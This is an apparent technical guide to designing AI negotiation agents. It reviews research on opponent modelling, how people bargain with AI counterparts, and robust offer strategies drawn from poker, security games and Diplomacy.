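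This likelihood rule has no separate noise parameter, so the scoring scale determines how much noise the rule assumes. If an offer is worth 600 points to one type and 300 to another, and the two types' totals are similar, the first type is about twice as likely to make the offer. Adding 1,000 points to every outcome would reduce that ratio to about 1.2 without changing what anyone wants. A designer who adopts the method today should replace this rule with the logit rule and a fitted precision parameter.

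In the job scenario, 86% of the agent's negotiations with people ended in full agreement, compared with 72% of those between two people. On average, the agent scored higher than people in both scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant only when it played England or the job candidate. Updating on types may not be the main reason for its success. Kraus notes that the agent calculated the value of each offer and the loss from delay, while people seemed to pay more attention to an offer's content than to its value.

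Its successor, the KBAgent, added a population model, which used a fairly small database of other people's negotiations to estimate which proposals the counterpart would accept and which ones they would make. Although it met each person only once, the KBAgent scored higher than the QOAgent and significantly higher than people in both roles of both scenarios. This is good evidence that data on how people in general behave are useful even to an agent that will never meet the same person twice.

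The KBAgent lost this advantage when Kraus's group let people type freely instead of using menus. Its scores were relatively low because people in a chat settled one issue at a time, while the agent kept proposing complete deals. A revised agent, NegoChat, handled partial agreements and scored significantly better, partly at the human players' expense.

Bayesian updating helps much less when the types do not resemble real people. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 129 people divide books, hats and balls with five agents for real money. Four of the agents used Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about the other player, but the only opponents they considered were strategies that had emerged from training among machines. These four averaged between 5.5 and 6.2 points out of 10. The fifth agent, which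 had no such opponent model, averaged 6.5, and people bargaining with each other averaged 6.9. The gap between the fifth agent and the best of the other four could be chance. Two of those four had also been selected for being cooperative or fair rather than for their own scores, but the two selected for their own scores did worst.

### Language models that know but do not use it

An LLM can track a counterpart's priorities without any formula. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, May 2026) investigated whether this makes it a better negotiator. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery, color and warranty. Each side had private weights for the terms. In some negotiations, the prompt also gave the buyer, the seller or both a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations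 under each condition and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

An LLM judged each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the direction that side preferred, such as a lower price. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the talks, but this is less impressive because they had a list of those features in front of them. Agents without the list did better than chance but much worse than agents with it.

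The outcome measure runs from 0, where an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal. When only the seller had the list, the seller's average fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The failure rate also rose from 13% to 22%. When only the buyer had the list, the buyer's result barely changed.

To find out why, Cosentino and colleagues checked whether an agent that made a concession also gained on its own priorities in the same offer. Usually it gained nothing or ended up worse off on them. Sellers gave buyers the model or interior they wanted and then charged about the same price as when the buyer had given way. In 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price depended only weakly on how much either side cared about price, but strongly on the first price named, which apparently anchored both agents. Requiring each agent to write down what it would give and what it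 wanted in return did not make the deals more efficient, and it raised the failure rate among informed agents from 13% to 20%.

These were models from 2025 bargaining with copies of themselves, so the effect may differ in size for newer models or human counterparts. Some newer models still learn slowly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between LLMs in which the buyer had private information about demand. The prompts did not explain how to update beliefs, and the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the Bayesian equilibrium. Some of the extra rounds were useful, since the strongest models took the most rounds and also reached the most efficient deals.

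A designer should therefore not assume that an LLM will act on what it has detected. This is another reason to use the LLM mainly to extract facts from the chat, and to have ordinary code update the probabilities and choose the next offer.

### Bluffing

A buyer with a $100 limit gains if the agent believes the limit is $80, so buyers with either limit have a reason to write "I can't go above $80". Economists call claims that cost nothing to make and can't be checked *cheap talk*. Suppose 90% of buyers with an $80 limit would make the claim, and 60% of buyers with a $100 limit would too. If the agent starts out thinking the two limits are equally likely, the message raises the probability of an $80 limit from 50% to only 60%. If both groups make the claim equally often, the agent should ignore it. A link to a similar desk for $78 is better evidence, because a buyer who hasn't found such a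 desk can't send one.

Refusals can also be bluffs. If buyers learn that the agent lowers its price after every refusal, those with a limit of $100 will start to refuse $75 on purpose. Without bluffing, and with a divisor of 10, they would refuse it 7.6% of the time. If bluffing raises that to 30% and the other buyers behave as before, a buyer who refuses has a 56% chance of having an $80 limit, instead of 83%. The agent's success can therefore make its model outdated, so the designer should keep re-estimating refusal rates from recent negotiations.

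Lin and Kraus point out that several agents, including the QOAgent, make some of their choices at random, which makes them harder to manipulate. If a buyer can't be sure that refusing an offer will lead to a lower price, they risk losing the desk by refusing. Kraus and Daniel Lehmann's older Diplomat agent, which played the board game Diplomacy, estimated its rivals' personality traits, such as their attitude to risk, to judge whether they would keep their promises. It played well, but in too few games to support firm conclusions.

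### Dialect, age and language

An agent that reads free text also picks up clues about who is writing, and it may mistake differences in how people communicate for differences in what they want. A buyer writing in a second language may refuse an offer because he misread the delivery terms, and the agent could wrongly infer that his price limit is low. An older buyer may answer the next day because she checks messages less often, but a model trained on quick replies could conclude that she is reluctant.

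Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than they did speakers of Standard American English, even when the texts had the same meaning. An LLM that makes similar guesses about income from a buyer's dialect could change its estimate of the most he will pay before he has made an offer.

Groups can differ in how they bargain, and an agent can profit from those differences. Lin and Kraus describe an agent by Ron Katz and Kraus that kept separate records for men and women and learned when to use them. In repeated one-shot games, each against a new person, it earned more than a version that did not distinguish between men and women. But such an agent has little other information about each person, because it sees only one decision from them. In a longer negotiation, the person's own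 behavior soon matters more. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another have the $80 limit. After one refusal of $75, with a divisor of 10, the estimated probabilities that a person has that limit are 86% and 80%. The refusal raises each estimate by more than 30 points, and the two groups' estimates then differ by only 6.

Leaving group traits out of the model therefore does the user little harm when the talks last more than a round or two. Deleting a field for age or gender is not enough if an LLM still reads the raw messages, which can reveal those traits. The designer can test for this by rewriting a refusal in different dialects, or with a second-language speaker's mistakes, and checking whether the agent's estimate of the counterpart's limit changes.

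## Allowing for changed behavior when people know they face an AI

Most of the data behind the models described so far comes from people bargaining with other people. When people know they are facing an AI, they usually offer it less. Experiments have had mixed results on whether they also refuse more of its offers. A designer who has fitted an acceptance curve to negotiations between humans therefore has to check it against negotiations in which the counterpart knew they were facing an AI.

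### Why a model of human bargaining may not carry over

The comparison of payoffs in Fehr and Schmidt's formula makes much less sense when the other side is a machine that cannot spend money. A bicycle seller who would feel bad about taking $50 of the $60 surplus from a student may feel nothing about taking it from a bot, so his β drops toward zero and he demands more. He may also not mind a bot getting more than he does, so his α drops too and he accepts lower prices. These changes have opposite effects on the agent's result, so the designer can't guess the net effect.

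The seller may also expect a machine to make decisions differently from a person. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 people rated decision-making on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). Ratings averaged 8.35 for an AI and 4.33 for a typical person. In a one-shot ultimatum game, people who thought they were facing an AI behaved more as equilibrium theory predicts. A seller who thinks a bot never takes offense has less reason to fear that a harsh demand will end the talks.

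A low offer from a machine may seem less like a deliberate insult. Across four experiments with 2,425 people in *AI-induced indifference*, participants blamed an AI less than a human for the same unfair treatment. Since people refuse bad offers partly to punish bad intentions, they should refuse them less often when they come from an AI.

### The three-stage game against GPT-5.4

Fu and colleagues tested these ideas by rerunning the three-stage game with 78 participants at the University of Osaka, split into three groups of 26. People in the first group played against each other. The second group played against GPT-5.4, whose points went to nobody. The third also played against GPT-5.4, but knew that its points might affect someone's pay. Everyone played ten rounds and drew a new role each time. GPT-5.4's prompt contained the rules and an instruction to earn as many points as possible.

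| Opponent | Average opening offer by people | Equal splits, out of 130 offers | Share of offers below 50 that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 27 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4, points go to nobody | 38.2 | 9 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4, points may go to a person | 38.3 | 11 | 97.6% |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered each other, which is only about $2 on a $60 surplus. But the agent should not infer from the lower offer that the seller's minimum is higher, because he may just be less generous to machines.

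The acceptance rates of 85.3% and 86.0% are weak evidence that people treat human and AI proposers alike. Human proposers made many different offers, while GPT-5.4 offered 40 points in 128 of 130 cases. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about how people respond when an AI makes a different offer, such as 20 points. Even if every decision were independent, the true difference between the two rates could be anywhere from about −8 to +10 percentage points. The uncertainty is larger than that because each person made about five of these decisions.

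The gap between the two rates also grew over time. In the last five rounds, people were less likely to accept a low offer from a human than from the AI. Fu and colleagues suggest that people had learned to see a human's low offer as intentional. People who faced the AI also reported less anger and disappointment. Fewer said they had punished unfair offers, and slightly more said they had probed for the lowest offer their opponent would take.

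Refusals were also less final with GPT-5.4. Between humans, most rounds that went past the first offer ended without a deal, but only 5 of 38 did when people faced GPT-5.4 and its points went to nobody. GPT-5.4 contributed to some of this difference, since it made 20 of those 38 refusals and usually followed them with generous counteroffers. Even so, a designer who has used human talks to estimate how much a refusal loses should estimate it again for the agent.

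### When a person gets the machine's money

The third group matters because a real agent bargains for somebody. At the end, the computer picked one of the ten rounds for payment. Participants had a 50% chance of being paid for their own points in that round. Otherwise, they were paid for the points of a GPT-5.4 agent that had played the same role against another participant. Anything a participant conceded to the AI could therefore increase another participant's payment.

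The instructions stated that participants' own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, but participants had to work out for themselves that their opponent's earnings might go to someone else. Afterward, 24 of the 26 said they had known this, and 11 said it had influenced their decisions at least to some extent.

Knowing that the AI's points could go to a real person did not make people's opening offers more generous on average, but they refused only 3 of 126 low offers, compared with 18 of 129 when the AI's points went to nobody. Self-interest can't explain the drop, because participants' own points counted only half the time under this rule, so they lost less by refusing. Inequity aversion can't explain it either, since being 20 points behind a real person should bother people more than being 20 points behind a machine. The most likely explanation is that people did not want to take money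 from someone who had done nothing wrong. A designer can represent this by adding a term γ*y* to the value of accepting, where *y* is what the agent's user would get and γ is how much the counterpart cares about that.

The 97.6% is probably higher than an agent buying a bicycle could expect. All participants in this group stood to gain if others were kind to the AI agents, which may have encouraged them to be kind in return. A seller has no such tie to the buyer. The sample is small, and a few stubborn people could have made most of the 18 refusals, although a regression that allowed for repeated decisions by the same person still found a difference. Everyone came from one university and earned about 2,300 yen, roughly $15.

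A much larger experiment, reported in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), found less benefit from a human beneficiary. In it, 2,234 people in the United States divided 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made every decision, which separated the effect of the label from the effect of a machine's behavior. Players did not know their own label.

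In groups that included both players labeled human and players labeled AI, those labeled AI earned about 18% less. When players labeled human faced one opponent with each label, their first proposals offered 3.3 points to the opponent labeled human and 2.4 to the one labeled AI. Being left out of deals explained 29% of the earnings gap, and worse terms within deals explained the rest. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

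Some groups read that the AI players acted independently, and others read that a person might have delegated decisions to them. The gap was £0.160 per round in the groups told the AI acted independently and £0.148 in the groups told about a possible delegator. That difference could easily be chance, though the data do not quite rule out a modest benefit from mentioning the person.

Neither experiment clearly showed that people offer an AI more when a human benefits. The large effect in Osaka was on whether people accepted the AI's offers, where a refusal directly takes money from somebody. In the three-person game, a player who dislikes a proposal can just make another one, and the wording "might have delegated" is vaguer than a payment rule. Saying whom the agent acts for may therefore help it get its offers accepted without bringing better offers from the other side.

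### Why the experiments disagree

In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) found that people refused disadvantageous offers more often from an AI than from a human, and felt worse about them. They also refused offers in their own favor less often when these came from an AI. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) found that people mostly did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents. It made no difference whether the algorithm imitated people, maximized its gains or came without an explanation. But people were more willing to give up money when a human would receive the algorithm's earnings.

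The number of rounds may explain part of this clash. Borthakur and colleagues used 21 rounds, which gives people a reason to refuse a bad offer in the hope of better ones later. Ozkes and colleagues used a one-shot game, where a refusal can't lead to a better offer. The size of the offers probably matters too. GPT-5.4 usually offered 40 points in Osaka, which was fairly generous, so even people who resent unfair offers from machines had little to object to. If so, people accept offers from humans and AIs at similar rates near an equal split, and the rates diverge as offers get worse. Nobody seems to have tested this by having humans and AIs make the same wide range of offers in the same game.

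The evidence on offers is more consistent. Fabian Dvorak's team had more than 3,000 people play five games, including the ultimatum game, according to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026). Proposers offered less when an LLM made the responder's decision, as Fu and colleagues report. By contrast, Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) found that people divided resources among human and AI recipients in similar ways, in a task that involved no bargaining. Perhaps people offer an AI less mainly because they expect it to accept less, not because they care less about it, but comparing such different tasks provides only weak evidence for this.

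Acceptance rates also leave out people who would rather not deal with an AI. In a study of 480 people, *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) let responders choose between a human, a human with an AI decision aid and an autonomous AI. Many preferred a human even when this cost them money. The participants in Osaka had no such choice. Suppose that 10% of bicycle sellers stop replying when the agent introduces itself, and 86% of the others accept its offer. The overall acceptance rate is then 77%, but a designer who counts only completed conversations will record 86%.

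One finding favors the agent. Fu and colleagues report that in Shen and Jin's *Bargaining with Algorithms* (2024), which used imagined purchases, consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm had named the price. These consumers thought the algorithm's price was more accurate and better informed. An ultimatum game can't produce this effect, because both players know exactly how much money they are dividing. In a bicycle sale, the value is uncertain, so an AI's first offer may anchor the other side more strongly than a person's would.

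### What people expect an AI opponent to do

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three for a £3 prize. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against the LLMs, and more of them guessed 0 against the LLMs.

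In a group of three, a player's own guess makes up a third of the average, so a level-1 player who aims exactly at the target guesses 28.6 and a level-2 player guesses 16.3. By this measure, the students reasoned about one step ahead against people and a little further against LLMs. Half of them guessed lower against the LLMs, by 18 points on average, while some guessed higher. The shift came mainly from the 17% who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tasks.

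Every student played against people first, so some may have guessed lower against the LLMs because they had thought about the game for longer. The students also overestimated the LLMs, both of which guessed 50, but this didn't hurt their results because any guess below 50 would have won.

In a level-k model, the designer needs to estimate both the person's own level and the level that the person attributes to the agent. The designer should raise the attributed level mainly for people who can reason several steps ahead, because someone who never thinks about the other side's strategy won't react to a cleverer opponent. In a quantal response model with separate beliefs about other people's noise, the equivalent change is to raise the precision that the counterpart expects of the agent.

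Students who guessed 0 explained that they expected the LLMs to reason well or, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Both beliefs can lead to 0 in the guessing game, but they can have opposite effects in bargaining. In the sealed-bid trade, a seller with cost *c* who expects the agent to play the equilibrium asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. A seller who expects a cooperative agent to bid its user's true value asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/3, the same as a level-1 seller, because true values and random bids are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one unit stands for $200, the second seller asks for about $17 more. The designer needs to know which belief is more common among sellers, but guesses of 0 don't show this.

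People may not always expect an AI to behave differently from a person. Before playing, the participants in Osaka predicted that GPT-5.4 and people would make similar offers, and they overestimated how generous each would be when playing the other.

### Fitting a separate curve

The designer should record, for every negotiation, whether the counterpart knew that they were dealing with an AI and whether the agent said whom it was acting for. A logit acceptance curve can then include both facts:

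log-odds of acceptance = *a* + *b* × price + *D* × (*c* + *d* × price) + *e* × *P*

Here *D* is 1 if the counterpart knew about the AI and 0 otherwise, and *P* is 1 if the agent also named its user. *c* shifts the whole curve, *d* changes how strongly acceptance depends on price, and *e* measures the effect of naming the user. Without *d*, knowing about the AI would change the log-odds of acceptance by the same amount at every price, which is doubtful if people punish machines mainly for very low offers.

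A new agent will have little data on sellers who know they face an AI, so it should start from the human curve and adjust it gradually as that data accumulates. Suppose that 86% of sellers accept $160 from a person, and the designer gives this figure the weight of 40 sellers. If 14 of the first 20 sellers who know they face an AI accept $160, the new estimate is (34.4 + 14)/60, or 81%. If the acceptance rate is still 70% after 200 such sellers, the estimate falls to 73%.

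Whatever the law says about disclosing that it is an AI, the agent should usually say truthfully that it is buying the bicycle for a person who will ride it. The evidence that this helps is thin, but it has almost no downside as long as the agent keeps the buyer's price limit private. An avatar seems less likely to help. Sondern and colleagues, as summarized by Fu and colleagues, found that people imagining a job negotiation expected to trust an AI counterpart less than a human one, and that giving the AI an avatar did not change this.

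### Experienced counterparts and large deals

None of these experiments shows how a supplier behaves after a year of monthly negotiations with the same bot. In the Osaka experiment, people's opening offers fell by about one point per round, and by the later rounds they accepted nearly all of the AI's low offers. Ten rounds in an hour may be enough to learn the rules but not to find a particular agent's weaknesses. GPT-5.4 almost always opened at 40 and accepted nearly any offer of 39 or more, and a professional would probably discover that threshold and exploit it.

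The effect of large stakes is just as uncertain. The most anyone could win in Godazgar and colleagues' game was £3.06, so rejecting a machine's unfair offer cost little. A supplier with a $500,000 contract may accept one. People may also care less about the other side's earnings when the money goes to Walmart than when it goes to another student. The closest evidence is Chen and Huang's 2026 study of supply-chain negotiations between human retailers and LLM suppliers. As Fu and colleagues describe it, most results resembled those between humans, but the LLMs got higher wholesale prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange structured offers.

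## Turning predictions into offers

Once the agent has an acceptance curve, it should choose the offer with the highest expected gain, including what it can still get if the offer is refused. This simple rule can do badly when the curve is slightly wrong. Most research on protecting an agent from its own mistaken model comes from games like poker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Some of those methods can be adapted to bargaining, but others lose their guarantees.

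### The expected-value rule

Suppose the agent divides 100 points and offers the counterpart *x*. Let *P*(*x*) be the chance that she accepts and *V* the agent's expected gain if she refuses. The agent should choose the *x* that maximizes

*P*(*x*) × (100 − *x*) + (1 − *P*(*x*)) × *V*

Gains are measured relative to walking away, so *V* is 0 if a refusal ends the talks. For a final offer, assume this acceptance curve:

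*P*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*x* − *m*)/5))

The counterpart accepts an offer of *m* half the time, and *m* is low if she is tolerant. If *m* is 30, she accepts the three-stage game's equilibrium offer of 16 only 6% of the time, so it earns the agent about 5 points on average. The best offer is 42, which she accepts 92% of the time and which earns the agent about 53 points on average.

The best offer is well above *m* because the agent loses its whole share if she refuses. At an offer of 30, one more point raises the chance of acceptance by about 5 percentage points. With 70 points at stake, that gains the agent about 3.5 points on average, and it gives up only half a point on average because she accepts half the time. The agent should keep raising its offer until the gain from extra acceptances no longer exceeds the points it gives up, which happens near 42.

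Now suppose the agent does not know whether *m* is 30 or 40:

| Offer | Average gain if *m* = 30 | Average gain if *m* = 40 | Average gain if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 42 | 53 | 35 | 44 |
| 48 | 51 | 43 | 47 |
| 51 | 48 | 44 | 46 |

An agent loses about 9 points if it offers 42 when *m* is really 40 and the best offer is 51, but only about 5 if it offers 51 when *m* is really 30. Overestimating the counterpart's tolerance therefore loses more points than underestimating it, so an uncertain agent should be more generous. If both values are equally likely, the best offer is about 48, but an agent that used the average *m*, 35, would offer only 46.

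The asymmetry depends on how much the agent loses if the counterpart refuses its offer. If the agent is buying a bicycle and two equally good ones are for sale nearby, it loses little when a seller refuses, so it can offer less.

### What a refusal leaves

In the three-stage game, equilibrium theory puts *V* at 36 points, while the rounds between people in Osaka suggested at most about 11. With *m* at 30, the best offer is 37 if *V* is 36, and 41 if *V* is 11. An agent that offers 37 when *V* is 11 earns 52.7 points instead of 54.2, a small loss because both offers are well above *m*.

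The value of continuing to negotiate depends on whether the counterpart stays, what the agent will offer next, and how much the user loses from delay. Of the negotiations between LLMs that Liang and Xu studied, 98.9% ended in agreement, but delay eliminated 21% to 34% of the surplus that an ideal immediate deal would have created. A designer who counts only completed deals would miss this loss.

The designer can also tell the agent to act more or less patient than its user is. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the patience stated in the prompts explained 90% of the variation in surplus shares that the experimental conditions produced. But each agent knew the other's stated patience. A bicycle seller cannot read the agent's prompt, so this setting may affect him much less.

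Ordinary code should check every offer against the user's limit before the agent sends or accepts it. In the same experiments, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The strongest group never did, but the check takes almost no computation and works with any model.

### Why a best response is fragile

*Exploiting play* means departing from equilibrium to gain from an opponent's predictable mistakes. The term is technical, and whether an agent should do this to a person is a separate moral question. Researchers have mostly studied exploiting play in two-player *zero-sum games*, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, but a best response to a model of the opponent does not.

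Rock-paper-scissors shows how much this can matter. Suppose a player gains 1 point for a win and loses 1 for a loss, and the agent's model predicts that the opponent will play rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. The best response is to play paper every time, which wins 40% of rounds, loses 30%, and averages 0.1 points per round. But if the opponent switches to scissors, the agent loses 1 point every round. The equilibrium strategy of playing each move a third of the time averages 0 whatever the opponent does, so by always playing paper the agent risks 1 point per round to gain 0.1.

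Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the problem in two-player Texas Hold'em poker. They recorded how seven poker programs played, built a model of each, and computed a response designed to beat that model. Each response beat its own target, but the responses' average results against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program ranged from a small gain to a heavy loss. One target, A60, played so badly that the response designed for it won 2.17 small bets (the game's basic betting unit) per hand, yet all six responses designed for other programs lost to A60.

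### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues' remedy was to assume that the model is only partly right. Their method has three steps:

1. Build a model of the opponent, and choose a probability *p* that the opponent will follow it.
2. Set up a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play as well as possible. The agent never learns which is the case.
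3. Solve this game for an equilibrium and play the agent's part of it.

The resulting strategy is a *restricted Nash response*. It is the ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* = 0 and a best response to the model when *p* = 1. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the modified game as two copies of the original. A coin toss that only the opponent sees decides which copy the two sides play.

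In the rock-paper-scissors example, the agent plays each move a third of the time unless *p* is above 83%. Between 83% and 95%, it plays paper two thirds of the time, rock one third, and never scissors. This earns 0.067 points per round if the model is right and loses at most 0.33 if it is wrong. That is two thirds of the best response's gain with one third of its risk. The agent always plays paper only when *p* is above 95%.

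The poker results show a similar trade-off. Johanson and colleagues chose *p* so that each strategy could lose only about 100 units per hand in the worst case. The table compares three of their targets, in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

| Target program | Best response: against target | Best response: average | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average | Near-equilibrium: against target |
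|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 across the same opponents, and the restricted responses averaged between 43 and 78. The restricted responses did much better than the near-equilibrium program against the opponents they were built for, and about as well against the others. Johanson and colleagues also proved that no strategy with the same worst-case loss earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response.

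Using a single *p* assumes the model is equally reliable everywhere. Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* introduced the *data-biased response*, which lets this probability vary from one decision to the next. A bicycle agent could trust its acceptance curve at 80% of the asking price, where it has thousands of records, and distrust it at 50%, where it has ten.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) adds a final check on how much the agent's strategy could lose. The agent treats a habit as real only once the data clearly distinguish it from equilibrium play, and then assumes the smallest departure from equilibrium consistent with the data. It computes a restricted response, calculates how much that exact strategy could lose to the worst possible opponent, and plays it only if the loss is within a set budget. Across 24 scripted opponents in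 a small poker game, it gained 6.2 times as much as an all-or-nothing agent that demanded stronger evidence. An agent that used the same evidence but alternated at random between equilibrium play and a best response exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6. The check means that a bad model of the opponent can reduce the agent's winnings but cannot raise its worst-case expected loss above the budget.

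### Safe exploitation

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm first conjectured that an agent could not exploit an opponent's mistakes without risk, then disproved this in 2015. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes Ganzfried and Sandholm's method. The agent starts with equilibrium play and keeps a running total of *gifts*, the points it gained because the opponent made moves that do badly even against an equilibrium strategy. It plays a best response to its model of the opponent only when the most it could lose by doing so is no larger than that total.

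A predictable opponent doesn't always give the agent gifts. In rock-paper-scissors, if the agent plays each move a third of the time, it averages 0 whatever the opponent plays. An opponent who plays too much rock therefore gives no gift, and no safe strategy can profit from the habit. Suppose the opponent also had a fourth move that loses to everything. Each time they used it, the agent would receive a gift of 1 point, enough to cover the most it could lose by playing paper for one round.

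The method requires an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore guarantee only that the agent will on average do no worse than the worst case of the strategy it would otherwise have played. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) likewise argues that the traditional standard is too strict, because strategies computed for complex games already have weaknesses.

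### Why the guarantees fail in bargaining

Both sides lose when they miss a good deal, so bargaining is not zero-sum. The worst possible opponent refuses every offer, so each one earns 0 in the worst case, and comparing worst cases cannot help the agent choose between them. Damer and Gini (2017) point out in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* that if the opponent has a punishing move like this, a method that only limits the worst-case loss plays the best response to its model of the opponent, however unreliable that model is.

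Equilibrium play is also risky. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) notes that outside two-player zero-sum games, a player who follows an equilibrium can earn arbitrarily little if others do not. The equilibrium offer of 16 is an example. The paper proposes assuming that the opponent either plays rationally or tries to hurt the agent, with a probability assigned to each. In *chicken*, two drivers head for a narrow bridge, and each can swerve or go straight. With the paper's payoffs, one equilibrium has each driver swerve 90% of the time. If the chance that the other driver is hostile exceeds 10%, the best choice is to swerve every time.

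Most bicycle sellers refuse offers because they want a better price, so a hostile opponent is a poor model of them. Ganzfried's framework also lets the designer replace the hostile opponent with a predictive model. Damer and Gini similarly combine a prediction with the assumption that the opponent pursues their own interests, and they limit the worst-case loss. In a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors, their cautious strategy earned 0.7 whether the prediction was right or the opponent responded optimally. The best response to the prediction earned 1.5 if the prediction was right and lost 0.5 if the opponent responded optimally, so it was the better choice only if the agent was more than 60% confident in the prediction.

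For an offer, the simplest equivalent is to combine the fitted curve with the curve of the toughest counterpart the data make plausible. In the 100-point example, an offer of 47 leaves the agent less than 2 points worse off than the best offer would, whether *m* is 30 or 40, so it is a sensible choice if the agent has no idea how likely each value is. Combining the curves protects the agent only against counterparts within the range it considered, so that range should be wide when the agent has few records.

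### Security games with people

The clearest tests of robust replies against people come from *security games*. A defender has too few guards to protect every target and chooses the probability of guarding each one. An attacker sees these probabilities and picks a target. The standard solution assumes a perfectly rational attacker and often makes several targets almost equally attractive to him. If a real attacker picks one that is slightly worse for himself, the defender may lose much more than expected.

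James Pita and colleagues addressed this in 2010 with a method called COBRA. It assumes that the attacker may choose any target nearly as good as the best one, and that he sees the guards as more evenly spread than they are. In experiments with people, COBRA did better than the solution for perfectly rational attackers. In 2011, Rong Yang and colleagues instead assumed that attackers follow the logit rule, and computed the defender's best response to those noisy choices. In experiments where people chose which of eight gates to attack, with three guards protecting them, Yang's method generally did better than both COBRA and the solution for perfectly rational attackers.

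Pita's group then proposed a robust rule called MATCH, which limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a multiple of what the attacker loses by making it. The rule doesn't require predicting the attacker's choices. MATCH did better than Yang's logit method, even after that method's precision had been refitted to more data, which suggested that modeling people might not be worth the effort.

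In 2013, Thanh Nguyen, Yang and colleagues responded with a model that kept the logit rule but replaced the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum of the target's reward, its penalty and the chance of meeting a guard. They fitted the weights to human choices. In experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games, the model clearly did better than MATCH. Security experts chose more rationally than online workers, and against them its advantage over MATCH was smaller, but the model still did better than the solution for perfectly rational attackers.

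These results suggest that noise alone is too simple a model, and that a robust rule can beat it. A model of what people pay attention to can beat both, given enough data. The attackers in these games had no relationship with the defender and no reason to feel insulted, so the experiments are weak evidence of how large the advantage would be in bargaining.

A bargaining agent could use a rule like MATCH when it has little data. If the agent's loss from a refusal, 100 − *x*, may be at most twice the counterpart's loss, *x*, the agent has to offer at least a third of the 100 points. If its loss can be no larger than hers, it has to offer at least half. The rule needs no acceptance curve, but somebody has to choose the multiple. Also, if the counterpart cares about fairness, she loses less than *x* by refusing an unequal offer.

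### Staying close to human play

Agents for chess and poker reached superhuman strength largely through *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. In two-player zero-sum games, self-play can in principle find a strategy that is safe against any opponent, including people. But when players also need to cooperate, many different conventions can work, and people use only a few of them. Copies trained together may settle on conventions that no human shares. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that agents inventing their own language would almost certainly not speak English.

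In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe and have to form alliances to win. An earlier agent, DORA, learned a two-player version by self-play and became superhuman at it. In the full game, it did well with copies of itself but poorly with agents that played like people.

Training an agent to imitate people avoids this problem but makes it weaker than the people it imitates. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in a method called *piKL*. Let τ(*a*) be the probability that a human would choose action *a*, and π(*a*) the probability that the agent will. The agent chooses π to maximize

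expected payoff − *w* × Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*))

where the sum, called the *KL divergence*, measures how far the agent's behavior departs from human behavior, and *w* is the weight on staying close to it. If *Q*(*a*) is the expected payoff of action *a*, the solution makes π(*a*) proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*w*)

This is the logit rule, except that it starts from how often people choose each action. If they chose every action equally often, it would be exactly the logit rule, with precision 1/*w*.

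Suppose that buyers open at $110 in 2% of bicycle negotiations, at $145 in 48%, and at $155 in 50%, and that the agent estimates average gains of $45, $40 and $35 from these openings. With *w* = $10, the agent opens at $110 in 4% of negotiations and at $145 in 59%. With *w* = $1, it opens at $110 in 86%. Because few buyers open as low as $110, the $45 estimate may be based on only a few records, and a larger *w* makes sense in that case.

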